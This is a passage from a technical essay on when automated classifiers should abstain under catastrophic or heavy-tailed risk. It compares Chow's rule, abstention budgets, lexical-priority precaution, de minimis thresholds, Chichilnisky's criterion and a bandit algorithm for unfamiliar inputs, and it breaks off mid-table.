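lowest average loss from errors = the maximum over t of E[min(r(x), t)] − ρt

The first term is the average loss under Chow's rule when an abstention costs t. The best t is the conditional risk at the point where the abstention limit is reached. A limit on abstentions therefore amounts to Chow's rule with an abstention cost that rises as the limit tightens. The limit gives high-stakes inputs no more priority than expected cost already does. Sawarni and colleagues instead give their policy a small fixed reward for abstaining, so the number of abstentions can vary.

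### Estimating the risk

TRECA, the method in *Treatment Responder Classification with Abstention*, jointly learns when to abstain and how to classify the remaining patients. It uses a doubly robust estimate of the loss. Such estimates usually combine a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the treatment, and remain accurate if either model is right.

For example, suppose the true recovery rate under treatment is 70% and half of the patients receive the treatment. The estimate of this rate starts from the outcome model's prediction. For each treated patient, it adds the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction, divided by the estimated probability of treatment.

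| Predicted recovery rate | Estimated probability of treatment | Average correction | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (wrong) | 50% (right) | 10 points | 70% |
| 70% (right) | 40% (wrong) | 0 | 70% |
| 60% (wrong) | 40% (wrong) | 12.5 points | 72.5% |

Even when both models are wrong, the estimate is off by only 2.5 points, because its bias is the product of their errors (10 points times a relative error of 25%). The final estimate can therefore improve quickly with more data even if each model improves fairly slowly, so TRECA's guarantees require only loose conditions on how fast the models converge.

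Expected shortfall also suits this kind of estimation because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is flat near its best t, so a small error in locating the start of the tail hardly changes the result. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus) uses this property to build estimates that are less sensitive to errors in their machine-learned inputs.

In experiments on two real-world datasets, TRECA learned rules with low regret (they did little worse than the best possible rule) while abstaining on a limited share of people. This is encouraging, but real records never show who was a responder, so any error rate computed from them must rely on an assumption such as monotonicity or on simulated outcomes.

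Monotonicity fails if the treatment harms some patients. The difference in recovery rates then equals the proportion of responders minus the proportion harmed. In group C, between 30% and 60% of patients could be responders, and up to 30% could be harmed. Kallus shows that the classifier is still useful as a treatment policy, because it maximises the average outcome minus a fixed cost of treatment whether or not monotonicity holds. However, the error probability could be as high as 60% in group C and as low as 25% in group B, so the system might be leaving the wrong group undecided and sending it for investigation.

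TRECA has extensions for cases where monotonicity or unconfoundedness fails. Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among patients with the same recorded features, treatment does not depend on how they would fare. Randomised trials guarantee this, but it can fail in hospital records because doctors may treat the patients who look sickest for reasons they never write down.

This task doesn't treat any patient's errors as catastrophic. In Kallus's version, a false positive has the same cost for every patient, and so does a false negative. If the two costs are also equal, the system abstains on the patients whose chance of being a responder is closest to 50%, regardless of how much an error could harm them. To protect a patient who might die from an allergic reaction, the designer would have to assign that patient a higher error cost.

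### A budget of 100 abstentions

In the running example, a 1% budget allows 100 abstentions, and the way the system ranks its requests determines what it gets for them.

| Use of the budget | Expected loss removed | Expected loss from errors | Total if each abstention costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 0 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| Highest error probability (100 routine requests) | 20 | 2,010 | 2,110 |
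| Highest probability times cost (100 rare requests) | 50 | 1,980 | 2,080 |

Many confidence-based systems rank cases by error probability alone. Such a system uses all its abstentions on routine requests, because their error probability is 2%, compared with 0.05% for the other requests. Ranking by error probability times the cost of an error reverses the order and removes two and a half times as much expected loss.

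But the last column shows that both ways of using the budget are worse than never abstaining if an abstention really costs 1. Fixing the share of abstentions hides this, because removing the riskiest cases always lowers the average risk of the rest. The bounded-abstention model therefore uses its whole allowance even when the system hardly ever makes a mistake.

The budget makes more sense if the reviewers are already on the payroll and would otherwise be idle. Handing them 100 requests then costs almost nothing, and abstaining on the rare ones saves about 50. Expected cost now gives the cautious operator a good reason to abstain on those requests, but only because the abstention cost is no longer 1. If the reviewers have other work, the value of that work is part of the abstention cost. An operator with both an abstention cost d and limited review capacity can have the system abstain when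 r(x) exceeds the larger of d and t.

Limited capacity also causes trouble when demand varies. Pietraszek's calculation assumes a constant flow of cases. On a day with 300 rare requests and room to hand over only 100, the system would commit on 200 that it would have handed over on an ordinary day.

### Risk concentrated in a few inputs

Abstaining on a small share of inputs can remove much more of the total risk when conditional risk varies widely between inputs. If r(x) follows a Pareto distribution with index α above 1, an input whose risk is exceeded by a share u of all inputs has a risk proportional to u^(−1/α). Integrating from 0 to ρ shows that the riskiest share ρ of inputs carries a fraction ρ^(1 − 1/α) of the total risk. The last two columns of the table give results for Chow's rule with no limit on abstentions, an abstention cost of 1 and an average conditional risk of 0.2.

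| Tail index of conditional risk | Risk carried by the riskiest 1% | Risk carried by the riskiest 5% | Share of abstentions under Chow's rule | Average loss under Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.199 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 1.0% | 0.190 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 1.7% | 0.166 |
| 1.2 | 46% | 61% | 1.7% | 0.116 |
| 1.1 | 66% | 76% | 1.2% | 0.078 |

Without abstention, the average loss would be 0.2 in every row. At an index of 3, abstaining reduces it by almost nothing. At 1.2, the riskiest 1% of inputs account for about 46% of the risk, and Chow's rule cuts the average loss by 42% while abstaining on less than 2% of inputs. Heavy tails can therefore be a strong reason to abstain selectively, even when the only goal is to minimize expected cost.

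A budget can give a finite average loss even when the average conditional risk is infinite, as long as each input's own risk is finite. At an index of 0.65, the mean and expected shortfall of r are both infinite, so the subtraction in step 4 is undefined. But abstaining on the riskiest 1% of inputs leaves an average loss of about 20 times the smallest conditional risk.

All of this requires risky inputs to be identifiable in advance. The tail indices that Chen and Wang gathered describe actual losses, which can vary enormously even if every input looked equally dangerous beforehand. In the variant of the running example where one error in 1,000 causes a loss of a million, almost all the losses come from a few errors, but every rare request has the same conditional risk of about 0.5, so no ranking can pick out the ruinous ones. Kallus proves in *Treatment Effect Risk* that the worst-affected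 10% of individuals do at least as badly on average as the worst 10% that an analyst can identify from recorded features. How much risk an abstention budget can remove likewise depends on how well the features identify risky inputs.

The ranking also depends on cost estimates, which heavy tails make unreliable. Overestimating a cost does limited harm, because the system cannot exceed its budget. In the running example, rare requests come first whenever the estimated cost of an error on one is above 400. Underestimating a cost is worse, since in the variant an analyst whose records contain no disaster would use the budget on routine requests.

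Errors in the probabilities also matter, even when they are used only to rank requests. A system that assigns rare requests a 0.01% chance of error instead of 0.05% still ranks rare and routine requests correctly by error probability. But when those probabilities are multiplied by the costs of error, the routine requests now come first, at 0.2 against 0.1.

With many categories of rare request, the abstention budget tends to go to whichever category happened to have a disaster. Suppose there are 20 categories of 100 requests each, all with the error probability and costs of the variant, and 50 past errors on record for each. On average, about one category will have a recorded disaster. If exactly one does, its estimated error cost is about 20,000, and it gets all 100 abstentions. The operator expects to save 1,000, but the true expected saving is about 50, the same as for any other category.

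## Lexical priority for avoiding catastrophe

To use an abstention budget well, the operator still has to estimate the cost of a disaster, and heavy tails make that estimate unreliable. Lexical priority doesn't require the estimate, because the operator decides only which outcomes count as catastrophic and the system then minimises their probability.

The most developed version of lexical priority comes from a dispute about the precautionary principle, which holds in environmental law that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. Critics had argued that no coherent decision rule could express this principle. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches replied in 2021 with a model based on lexical utilities, and Daniel Steel and Bartha extended it in 2023.

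### The lexical utility model

The model, as described by Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, has two utility functions:

- u₁ is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't.
- u₂ is an ordinary utility function that covers all other costs and benefits.

The harm threshold separates catastrophic outcomes from other outcomes. In *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) say that the people using the model decide where to set it.

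The rule ranks option B above option A if B has the higher expected u₁, or if their expected u₁ is equal and B has the higher expected u₂. Because u₁ is always −1 or 0, its expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. If several equally bad catastrophes can happen together, Steel and Bartha minimise their expected number instead. For a "terminal" catastrophe, after which nothing else matters, they minimise the probability that it happens at all.

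The model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Suppose someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one. Continuity requires some gamble between the good and bad outcomes to be exactly as attractive as the middling one. For a rare request in the running example, the good outcome is a correct answer, the middling one is an abstention with a loss of 1, and the bad one is an error with a loss of 1,000. Under expected cost, a gamble with a 0.1% chance of error (Chow's threshold) is exactly as attractive as abstaining.

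Under continuity, every input has an abstention threshold above zero. If the operator treats a loss of 1,000 as catastrophic in the lexical sense, continuity fails. Any chance of an error then makes committing worse than abstaining, so the threshold is zero.

### Abstaining at any price

Suppose the operator sets the harm threshold at 1,000, so that all errors on rare requests count as catastrophes but errors on routine requests do not. If abstaining can never lead to a catastrophe, the lexical rule abstains on all 100 rare requests. On the routine ones it follows Chow's rule and commits. This is what the cautious operator wanted, but the rule would do the same if the error probability on rare requests were one in a trillion. It would also do the same if each abstention cost a million, and the operator would then incur a cost of 100 million to avoid an expected loss of 50.

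The system commits on routine requests only because errors on them cannot reach the harm threshold. If all error costs followed the earlier Pareto distribution with index 0.65, about 1.1% of errors would cost more than 1,000. Each routine request would then have a 0.022% chance of catastrophe, and the system would abstain on all 10,000 requests. Estimated probabilities cause a similar problem because most neural classifiers compute them with a formula that never gives exactly zero. With a threshold of zero, these classifiers would abstain wherever any possible error is catastrophic.

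If the person who takes over can also cause a catastrophe, the system chooses whichever option has the smaller chance of one. If the system's probability of causing a catastrophe is 0.05%, it abstains when the person's is 0.04% and commits when the person's is 0.06%. Ordinary costs matter only when the two probabilities are exactly equal, which almost never happens.

Establishing which probability is smaller is also hard. For the difference between 0.05% and 0.04% to reach two standard errors, the operator would need records of about 360,000 cases handled by the system and as many handled by people. Distinguishing 0.05% from 0.049% would take about 40 million of each. With fewer records, the estimates may easily be in the wrong order, and the rule would then require the operator to follow them at any ordinary cost.

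The default may also be catastrophic in a different way. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne discuss health authorities that barred men who have sex with men from giving blood, as a precaution against infecting recipients with HIV. Some people regard this discrimination as a moral catastrophe in itself. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne add further levels of utility, so that a decision-maker can rank different kinds of catastrophe or trade them off against each other. Any reduction in the risk of infection justifies turning donors away if infection ranks first, but no reduction justifies it if discrimination ranks first.

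### Infinite cost

A simpler way to model absolute priority is to keep expected cost and assign an infinite cost to catastrophe. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses a medical example to show why this fails. A doctor can choose among three drugs that would cure a patient's otherwise fatal disease. The drugs have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of causing a fatal reaction.

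The third drug is obviously the best choice. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected cost. The rule permits the doctor to give any of them, including the one that kills a fifth of patients. With lexical utilities, the expected u₁ is −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 for the three drugs and −1 for leaving the patient untreated, so the doctor must give the third drug.

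Chow's rule can't rank committing and abstaining when both have an infinite expected cost. The lexical rule still can, because it compares probabilities of catastrophe. It also doesn't imply that a catastrophe is infinitely bad. On Smith's interpretation, a headache matters morally only once people have taken proper precautions against loss of life. So limiting losses, as Weitzman did, removes an infinite expected cost but doesn't weaken lexical priority.

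However, when only one option has any chance of catastrophe, both models rule it out, no matter how large its benefits. In Smith's example, both forbid driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, because the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone.

### The pragmatic defence

Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could outweigh any chance of a public health catastrophe. Bartha and DesRoches defend their model mainly as an accurate description of precautionary reasoning in actual cases, but also on practical grounds. Sometimes the probabilities and utilities are too vague for a standard calculation, or for deciding whether continuity holds. In other cases, people's preferences may be discontinuous across the realistic range of probabilities and utilities, even if they would accept some trade-off outside it. Steel and Bartha add that the model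 may be a good enough approximation and give better results in practice than one that requires precise probabilities.

It is easy to check whether the lexical rule is a good approximation for abstention. If every error on an input is catastrophic and abstaining is safe, the lexical rule always abstains, and Chow's rule also abstains whenever p(x) · E[C|x] exceeds d. With an error probability of 0.05% and an abstention cost of 1, the two rules agree if a catastrophe costs more than 2,000, so the operator does not need to know whether the true figure is a million or a billion. This is an advantage because raising the cap on losses from a million to a billion reversed the decision on rare requests in the heavy-tailed version of the running example.

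But this defends the lexical rule as a shortcut to minimising expected cost. In the original running example, a rare error costs 1,000, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer and raises the expected total by 50. The pragmatic defence gives no reason to accept that increase once the operator knows the costs and probabilities.

The shortcut also works best when abstaining is safe. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne note that Bartha and DesRoches give examples in which knowing that an outcome has a nonzero probability is enough. If abstaining carries its own risk of catastrophe, the operator has to know which of two small probabilities is lower.

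### Stefánsson's trilemma

Most harms come in degrees, so the harm threshold has to fall somewhere on a scale. Stefánsson argues that any lexical version of the precautionary principle then leads to hypersensitivity, choice cycles or paralysis.

Suppose a government is considering a lockdown during an epidemic and regards 2,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that there would be at most 1,999 without a lockdown, so the government decides that the economic gain justifies staying open. Then a fringe expert predicts 2,000. Few people trust this expert, but there is some chance that the prediction is right, so under lexical priority no economic gain can justify staying open. This is hypersensitivity, because a prediction of just one more patient reverses the decision, however large the economic gain.

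The threshold may have a practical basis, for example if hospitals can treat 1,999 patients and would have to turn away the next one. Stefánsson replies that even then only one patient would go untreated, which is tragic but hardly enough to explain such an extreme difference.

The threshold could instead be vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 patients is clearly not catastrophic and 2,000 clearly is. The government has a series of policies, each of which adds one patient and enough economic gain to make up for it. Each policy is better than the previous one, so the government moves step by step from 1,000 patients to 2,000. But the last policy risks a clear catastrophe and the first does not, so the first is better than the last under lexical priority, which makes the ranking circular.

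To avoid the cycle, a defender could say that somewhere in the series it becomes indeterminate which of two neighbouring policies is better. But cycles remain possible if the government may then choose either policy, and if it may choose neither, it may have no permissible option, because those two may be the only ones available.

An automated system is likely to be hypersensitive, because its programmer has to enter a number and the system must either commit or abstain. With the harm threshold at 1,000, an operator who puts the cost of a rare error at 999 would accept a cost of at most 0.4995 to avoid a 0.05% chance of it, while one who puts it at 1,000 would accept any cost. The earlier sections give no way to estimate the cost of a rare disaster to within a factor of ten, let alone to within the 0.1% that separates these two operators.

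### Catastrophes with no degrees

Some catastrophes may be binary, with a clear line between happening and nearly happening. Stefánsson accepts for the sake of argument that human extinction is one. For a business, permanent closure might be another. The harm threshold is then no longer arbitrary, but lexical priority is still hypersensitive to small changes in probability. Raising the probability of extinction from zero to any positive number rules an option out, whatever its benefits.

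Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed the critics' lawsuits. Stefánsson thinks the review and the courts were right, but doubts that anyone could justifiably be 100% certain that the collider was safe. If the critics' arguments raised the probability of disaster at all, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon the experiment.

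Stefánsson suspects that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel would accept this. They can also argue that the model describes the precautionary principle faithfully, in which case the problem lies in the principle. Steel and Bartha point out that every practical model, including those based on expected cost, leaves out some unlikely events.

The conclusion is easier to accept for a single experiment, which its organisers can cancel, than for a system that makes thousands of decisions. If every request carries some chance of catastrophe and abstaining carries none, the system always abstains. A more promising reply is to leave out unlikely events, but this means choosing a probability below which the rule ignores catastrophe.

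### Ignoring small probabilities

Shelly Kagan and others have objected that a theory with absolute prohibitions must forbid every risk of violating them, or none, or only those above an arbitrary threshold (traced in Lee-Stronach 2018, *Morality Under Risk*). In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that such theories can still give satisfactory guidance under risk.

The proposal is to leave out any outcome whose probability is de minimis, or small enough to ignore. Smith builds the same idea into the decision rule itself:

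1. List each option's possible outcomes and drop those with a probability below a threshold t.
2. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Rank the options lexically using the new probabilities.

For a rare request, this rule amounts to a ceiling of t on the probability of catastrophe. If the error probability is below t, the system leaves the error out of the calculation, so committing appears harmless and the system commits. If the probability is t or higher and abstaining is safe, the system abstains, no matter how much benefit committing would bring.

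A ceiling of this kind is a value-at-risk rule. Limiting the probability of losing 1,000 or more to 0.1% is the same as requiring value at risk, at a tail fraction of 0.1%, to stay below 1,000. The ceiling therefore doesn't depend on how large the losses in the tail are, so a system that follows it can be less cautious than one that follows Chow's rule. The table uses an error probability of 0.05% and an abstention cost of 1.

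| Cost of an error on a rare request | Chow's threshold | Decision under Chow's rule | Decision with a 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | commit | commit |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | abstain | commit |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | abstain | commit |

Adding a de minimis threshold to a rule meant to give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe can thus make a system take risks that minimizing expected cost would rule out. Smith avoids part of this problem by saying that people may ignore de minimis risks but don't have to. The theory may then permit both committing and abstaining, in which case the operator can't use it to choose between them.

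An operator could also keep Chow's rule and add the ceiling, so that the system abstains when the error probability exceeds the smaller of t and d / E[C|x]. The ceiling then makes a difference only when the average error cost is below d/t. With a ceiling of 0.1% and an abstention cost of 1, it adds caution only for errors that cost less than 1,000 on average, which excludes the worst catastrophes. To make the system abstain on the rare requests, the operator would need a ceiling below 0.05%, which is equivalent to using Chow's rule and valuing an error at more than 2,000.

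Ignoring an outcome can also make a safe option and a risky one look equally good. Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson describe two actions with the same results in every situation except one, where the second does worse. If that situation is de minimis, and so ignored, the theory permits either action. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, suggests breaking such ties by full expected utility, which always favours the safer action. But this works only for exact ties. If the riskier of two systems saves a cent per request, it ranks higher once its extra risk is ignored, and the tie-breaker doesn't apply.

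A precise ceiling doesn't remove hypersensitivity either. Stefánsson points out that a tiny increase in probability can push a risk above the ceiling, after which no benefit can justify it. A vague ceiling brings back cycles and paralysis, because a series of small increases can turn a negligible risk into one that clearly isn't negligible.

### Small chances that add up

In the running example, a rare request has a 0.05% chance of catastrophe. This is below a ceiling of 0.1%, so the system may commit on each of the 100 rare requests. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in the batch is 4.9%, almost fifty times the ceiling. If the operator handles one such batch a day, a catastrophe will happen about every twenty days, even though each decision is below the ceiling.

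If the ceiling applied to the whole batch, the system could commit on only two rare requests, and it would have no basis for choosing those two over the other 98. Dividing the ceiling equally would allow each request a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, so the system would abstain on all of them. As with expected shortfall, the result depends on whether the operator counts losses per decision or in total, and setting a ceiling doesn't settle that choice.

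A ceiling on the batch's chance of catastrophe also makes shared errors look safe. If one hidden flaw causes all the rare errors, so that either every rare request goes wrong or none does, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 4.9% to 0.05%, and the batch now passes. The expected number of catastrophes is still 0.05, but they would come a hundred at a time. This is an improvement if the catastrophe is terminal, because further ones make no difference, but not if each error harms a different patient.

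The same difficulty arises within a single decision. Smith imagines someone who enters a quarantine building without protection and has an 80% chance of being infected within an hour. The chance of infection in any one second is only about 0.02%. A person who ignores each of these small chances ends up ignoring the whole 80% chance.

There is also no obvious way to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose a pile of 10 million pills contains 10 poisoned pills and the rest are painkillers, and the ceiling is one in 5 million. If swallowing any poisoned pill is one outcome, its probability is one in a million and the rule forbids handing out a pill at random. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million and the rule does not forbid it.

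Grouping outcomes that are equally bad doesn't solve the problem. If the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people and so on, they become separate outcomes, and the rule permits a choice it forbade when fewer lives were at stake. Describing the outcomes as finely as possible is worse. Every pill, harmless or poisoned, then falls below the ceiling, so the rule ignores every outcome.

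Lee-Stronach's version avoids this collapse by comparing each outcome with the same action's most likely outcome, and the rule can never drop that most likely outcome. Smith objects that the result still depends on how finely an analyst describes the outcomes. This could easily happen with a language model. Suppose a model can word a correct answer in 1,000 equally likely ways and has a 0.05% chance of a catastrophic error. If all the correct wordings count as one outcome, the error is about 2,000 times less likely than that outcome. If each wording counts as a separate outcome with a probability of about 0.1%, the error is half as likely as any one of them, and the rule can no longer drop it.

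### Normic risk

Smith concludes that probability is the wrong measure for deciding which risks to ignore, because splitting an outcome into parts also splits its probability. The alternative is normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning the extent to which it would need a special explanation if it happened. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, such as a sudden loss of consciousness, but picking a poisoned pill at random would not, even if only one pill in a billion were poisoned.

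Smith gives outcomes whole-number ranks, with 0 for those that need no special explanation and higher ranks for more abnormal ones. The rule drops every outcome above a chosen rank and evaluates the rest using ordinary probabilities. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the ranks of A and B, because explaining either one is enough. Splitting an outcome into parts therefore can't push every part above the cut-off. Smith proves that the rule's recommendations stop changing once the outcomes are described in enough detail.

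For automated decisions, this theory makes the kind of evidence more important than the error rate. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that it would let people ignore high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, because such levels are abnormal. Smith replies that a very low average level does not make a high level in a particular sample abnormal, but that a high level would need an explanation if someone had tested that sample and found it safe. By the same reasoning, a measured error rate of 0.05% would not by itself allow an operator to ignore errors on rare requests. An independent check that blocks dangerous drug doses might allow the operator to ignore overdoses, because an overdose would then mean that the check had also failed.

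This is a sensible reason to prefer systems with independent safeguards, but it doesn't solve the accumulation problem. Suppose an error on any one rare request is abnormal enough to ignore. The rank of "at least one error among these requests" is the lowest of the individual ranks, so the operator may ignore that too, however many requests there are. The operator would be ignoring a 4.9% chance of catastrophe with 100 rare requests and a 99.3% chance with 10,000.

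Smith acknowledges that the theory could classify a highly probable outcome as de minimis and calls this troubling. Making the cut-off stricter when the stakes are high seems a reasonable response, but nobody has shown how much stricter it should be or how to rank a classifier's errors.

Lundgren and Stefánsson claim more generally that people should never ignore the most extreme risks. Smith replies with the example of a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so going there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking peace talks and starting a nuclear war. If the shopper counts this possibility, it could outweigh the shops' distances and prices. The example makes a good case for ignoring some severe outcomes, but an operator who is worried about rare requests and applies the same reasoning would abstain less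 often.

### Chichilnisky's criterion

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, gives extreme outcomes extra weight without giving them absolute priority. The paper has three axioms for ranking options:

- The ranking is linear and continuous in the utilities of the outcomes.
- It is sensitive to events of small probability.
- It is sensitive to events of large probability.

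Expected utility fails the second axiom because it is insensitive to small-probability events. A ranking is insensitive in this sense if, whenever it prefers one option to another, there is some probability ε so small that changing the outcomes of events rarer than ε can't reverse the preference. The proof that expected utility has this property, which Millner relied on, is short.

1. Suppose the expected utility of x exceeds that of y by δ, and every utility lies between −K and K.
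2. Change the outcomes of both options in any way on an event with a probability below δ/(6K).
3. Utilities in that event change by at most 2K, so each expected utility changes by less than δ/3.
4. The gap between the options shrinks by less than 2δ/3, so x is still ahead.

The word "insensitive" overstates this result. Expected utility weights every event by its probability. The value of ε depends on the two options and shrinks as they get closer, so expected utility, unlike a de minimis rule, has no fixed probability below which it ignores all events. Expected cost is sensitive to the 0.05% chance of error on a rare request, since the decision changes once the error costs more than 2,000. Chichilnisky's result does not show that Chow's rule gives that error too little weight.

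Chichilnisky proves that any ranking that satisfies all three axioms is a weighted average of expected utility and a second term. The second term is a "purely finitely additive" measure, which ignores any bounded range of states and puts all its weight at the far end of the scale. In Chichilnisky's example, the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each less likely than the one before, and the second term is the limit that utility approaches as the numbers increase. Both terms are ordinary numbers, so, unlike in the lexical model, a large enough benefit can outweigh the second term.

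The extreme term cannot be applied to the running example as it stands. A request has only two outcomes, a correct answer or an error with a fixed cost, so there is no endless series of ever less likely states. The operator would have to invent one. Suppose that less and less likely failures after committing have losses that approach a limit M, but add almost nothing to the expected cost, while an abstention always loses d. If w is the weight on the extreme term, the system should abstain when

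(1 − w) · p(x) · E[C|x] + w · M > d

When M is a million, the system commits on every request if w is below about 0.5 in a million. Between 0.5 and 0.8 in a million, it abstains only on rare requests, and above 0.8 in a million it abstains on all requests. The axioms require only that w lie strictly between 0 and 1, and they do not determine M. The operator could get almost the same decisions from Chow's rule by subtracting w · M from the abstention cost. When M is the same for all inputs, the extra caution isn't limited to rare, high-stakes inputs.

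The extreme term could single out rare requests if their worst loss were much larger than that of routine ones, but it would still not depend on how likely an error is. If engineers cut the error probability on rare requests from 0.05% to 0.005%, the expected cost from errors on those requests would fall tenfold, but w · M would stay the same. With w above one in a million, the system would abstain on rare requests both before and after the change.

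Chichilnisky's practical example is an electricity company that wants to maximise its expected output while minimising the probability of a blackout. The example is easier to apply because the operator can measure both quantities. But subtracting a penalty proportional to the probability of a blackout from expected output is the same as adding a fixed cost to every blackout. The result is an expected utility, which is insensitive to small-probability events by the paper's lemma. An operator who followed this example would be using Chow's rule with a higher error cost.

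## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs when losses are unbounded

Chow's rule requires an error probability and an average error cost for each input, and even lexical priority requires a probability of catastrophe. A system has none of these when an input is unlike anything in its records. It could learn them by committing and observing the result, but the first attempt might be catastrophic. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, work out when a system can accept the risk of learning this way and when it should abstain without trying.

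### The model

The problem is a contextual bandit with T rounds. In each round, a learner sees an input, chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. Each input x is a point in n-dimensional space, and its distance from the origin, |x|, measures how unfamiliar it is. The learner already has a way of answering that works well on familiar inputs, and in each round it either answers that way or abstains.

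- Abstaining always has a reward of 0.
- Committing has an average reward of r(x), which is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Liaw and Plaut reason that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an enormous benefit.
- The average reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz.
- The average reward is positive at the origin, so committing is right on the most familiar input.
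- After committing, the system observes the reward plus random noise. After abstaining, it learns nothing about what committing would have done.

In the running example, the reward is 1 minus the loss, so an abstention scores 0, a correct answer 1, an error on a routine request −9, and an error on a rare one −999.

Inputs arrive independently from an unknown distribution. The system's regret is the total average reward it misses by not always choosing the better action. A system that always abstains has a regret of at most T over T rounds, so the aim is sublinear regret, meaning regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

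The limit on how fast rewards change makes learning possible, because the result on one input is evidence about nearby inputs. It also means that the lowest possible average reward from committing falls as inputs become less familiar, to about −L · D at distance D. If the distances are heavy-tailed, the losses from always committing can be heavy-tailed with the same tail index.

### Two impossibility results

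Liaw and Plaut first show why some caution is necessary. If the mean distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, as it is for the Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a tail index of 1), then there is a reward function for which every algorithm that always commits on the first round has infinite expected regret.

1. Let r(x) = 1 − L|x|, which satisfies all the assumptions.
2. Abstaining on the first input would score 0, so committing has a regret of at least L|x| − 1.
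3. The mean of |x| is infinite, so the mean of this regret is infinite too. Regret is never negative on any round, so nothing the system does later can reduce it.

The result also covers an algorithm that commits on the first round with a fixed probability, such as 1%, or that waits a fixed number of rounds before committing. Standard bandit algorithms fail here because they start by trying every action. An algorithm can avoid infinite regret only if its decision to commit depends on how far away the input is.

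But caution is not always enough. If every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the length of the run, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

1. Compare two possible reward functions. In the good case, r(x) = 1 everywhere. In the bad case, r(x) = 1 − L|x|, which is 1 − LT on every input that arrives.
2. Until the system commits for the first time, it sees nothing that distinguishes the two cases. The probability that it ever commits, q, is therefore the same in both.
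3. In the bad case, a single commit has a regret of LT − 1, so the expected regret is at least q(LT − 1).
4. In the good case, never committing has a regret of T, so the expected regret is at least (1 − q)T.
5. Whatever q is, at least one of these grows in proportion to T.

With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, a system that never commits misses a gain of 10,000 in the good case. A single trial would show which case holds, but in the bad case it loses 9,999, almost as much as the system could gain in the good one. If the system tosses a coin to decide whether to try, its expected regret is about 5,000 in either case.

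### The algorithm

Between these extremes, some inputs are close enough to the origin for a mistake to be affordable. The algorithm tries only those.

1. Mark out a trusted region containing every input within a distance of ln T from the origin.
2. Divide the region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. When an input falls outside the region, abstain.
4. When it falls inside, take the average reward from the k earlier commits in its bin. Add a margin for noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and a margin of L√n · w for differences between inputs in the same bin.
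5. If the sum is below zero, the bin is almost certainly harmful, so abstain there from now on.
6. Otherwise, commit and update the average.

For half a million rounds and one-dimensional inputs, the trusted region extends 13.1 units on each side of the origin and contains about 2,100 bins. If L = 1, no commit inside it can have an average reward much below −13. The radius works like the caps on error costs discussed earlier, except that the system abstains on inputs whose losses might exceed the cap instead of understating larger losses.

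Inside the region, the algorithm is optimistic, like ordinary bandit algorithms. The noise margin is infinite in a bin with no commits, so the system always commits in a new bin and keeps committing there until the evidence rules out a positive average. This is acceptable when the noise is small, because serious harm soon becomes obvious. The table gives typical figures for half a million rounds, L = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, calculated from the formula for the noise margin with the usual constant in the inequality behind it.

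| Average reward in the bin | Commits before the system stops | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | about 110 | 110 |
| −4 | 7 | 28 |
| −12 | 1 | 12 |

### The regret bound

Liaw and Plaut prove that, for inputs from any fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most a constant times

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(|x| ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the size of the noise. The second term comes from abstaining outside the trusted region, where each abstention misses a reward of at most 1. The first comes from mistakes inside it. The system has to pay for discovering each harmful bin, and smaller bins mean more of them. It may also never identify bins whose average is only just below zero. Each commit there loses an amount proportional to w at most, so smaller bins reduce this loss. The chosen value of w balances the two.

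Both terms are sublinear, because the share of inputs beyond ln T approaches zero for any fixed distribution. For a normal distribution, the second term soon becomes negligible. For a power law with tail index α, it is of order T/(ln T)^α, which is barely sublinear. With α = 1, halving the share of inputs the system refuses to try requires squaring T, so a system designed for half a million rounds would have to run for 250 billion. An operator who knows the tail can set the radius at T^c for a small c, which reduces this term to T^(1−cα), but the largest possible loss from a single commit then grows like T^c instead of ln T.

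A system that abstains on inputs with heavy-tailed losses misses some rewards rather than risking disaster. It gives up the most when committing would have been safe.

The first term has a different weakness. Always abstaining guarantees a regret of at most T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. The table shows how long that takes for the first term alone, ignoring constants.

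| Dimensions of the input | Growth of the first term, ignoring logarithms | Rounds before it falls below T |
|---|---|---|
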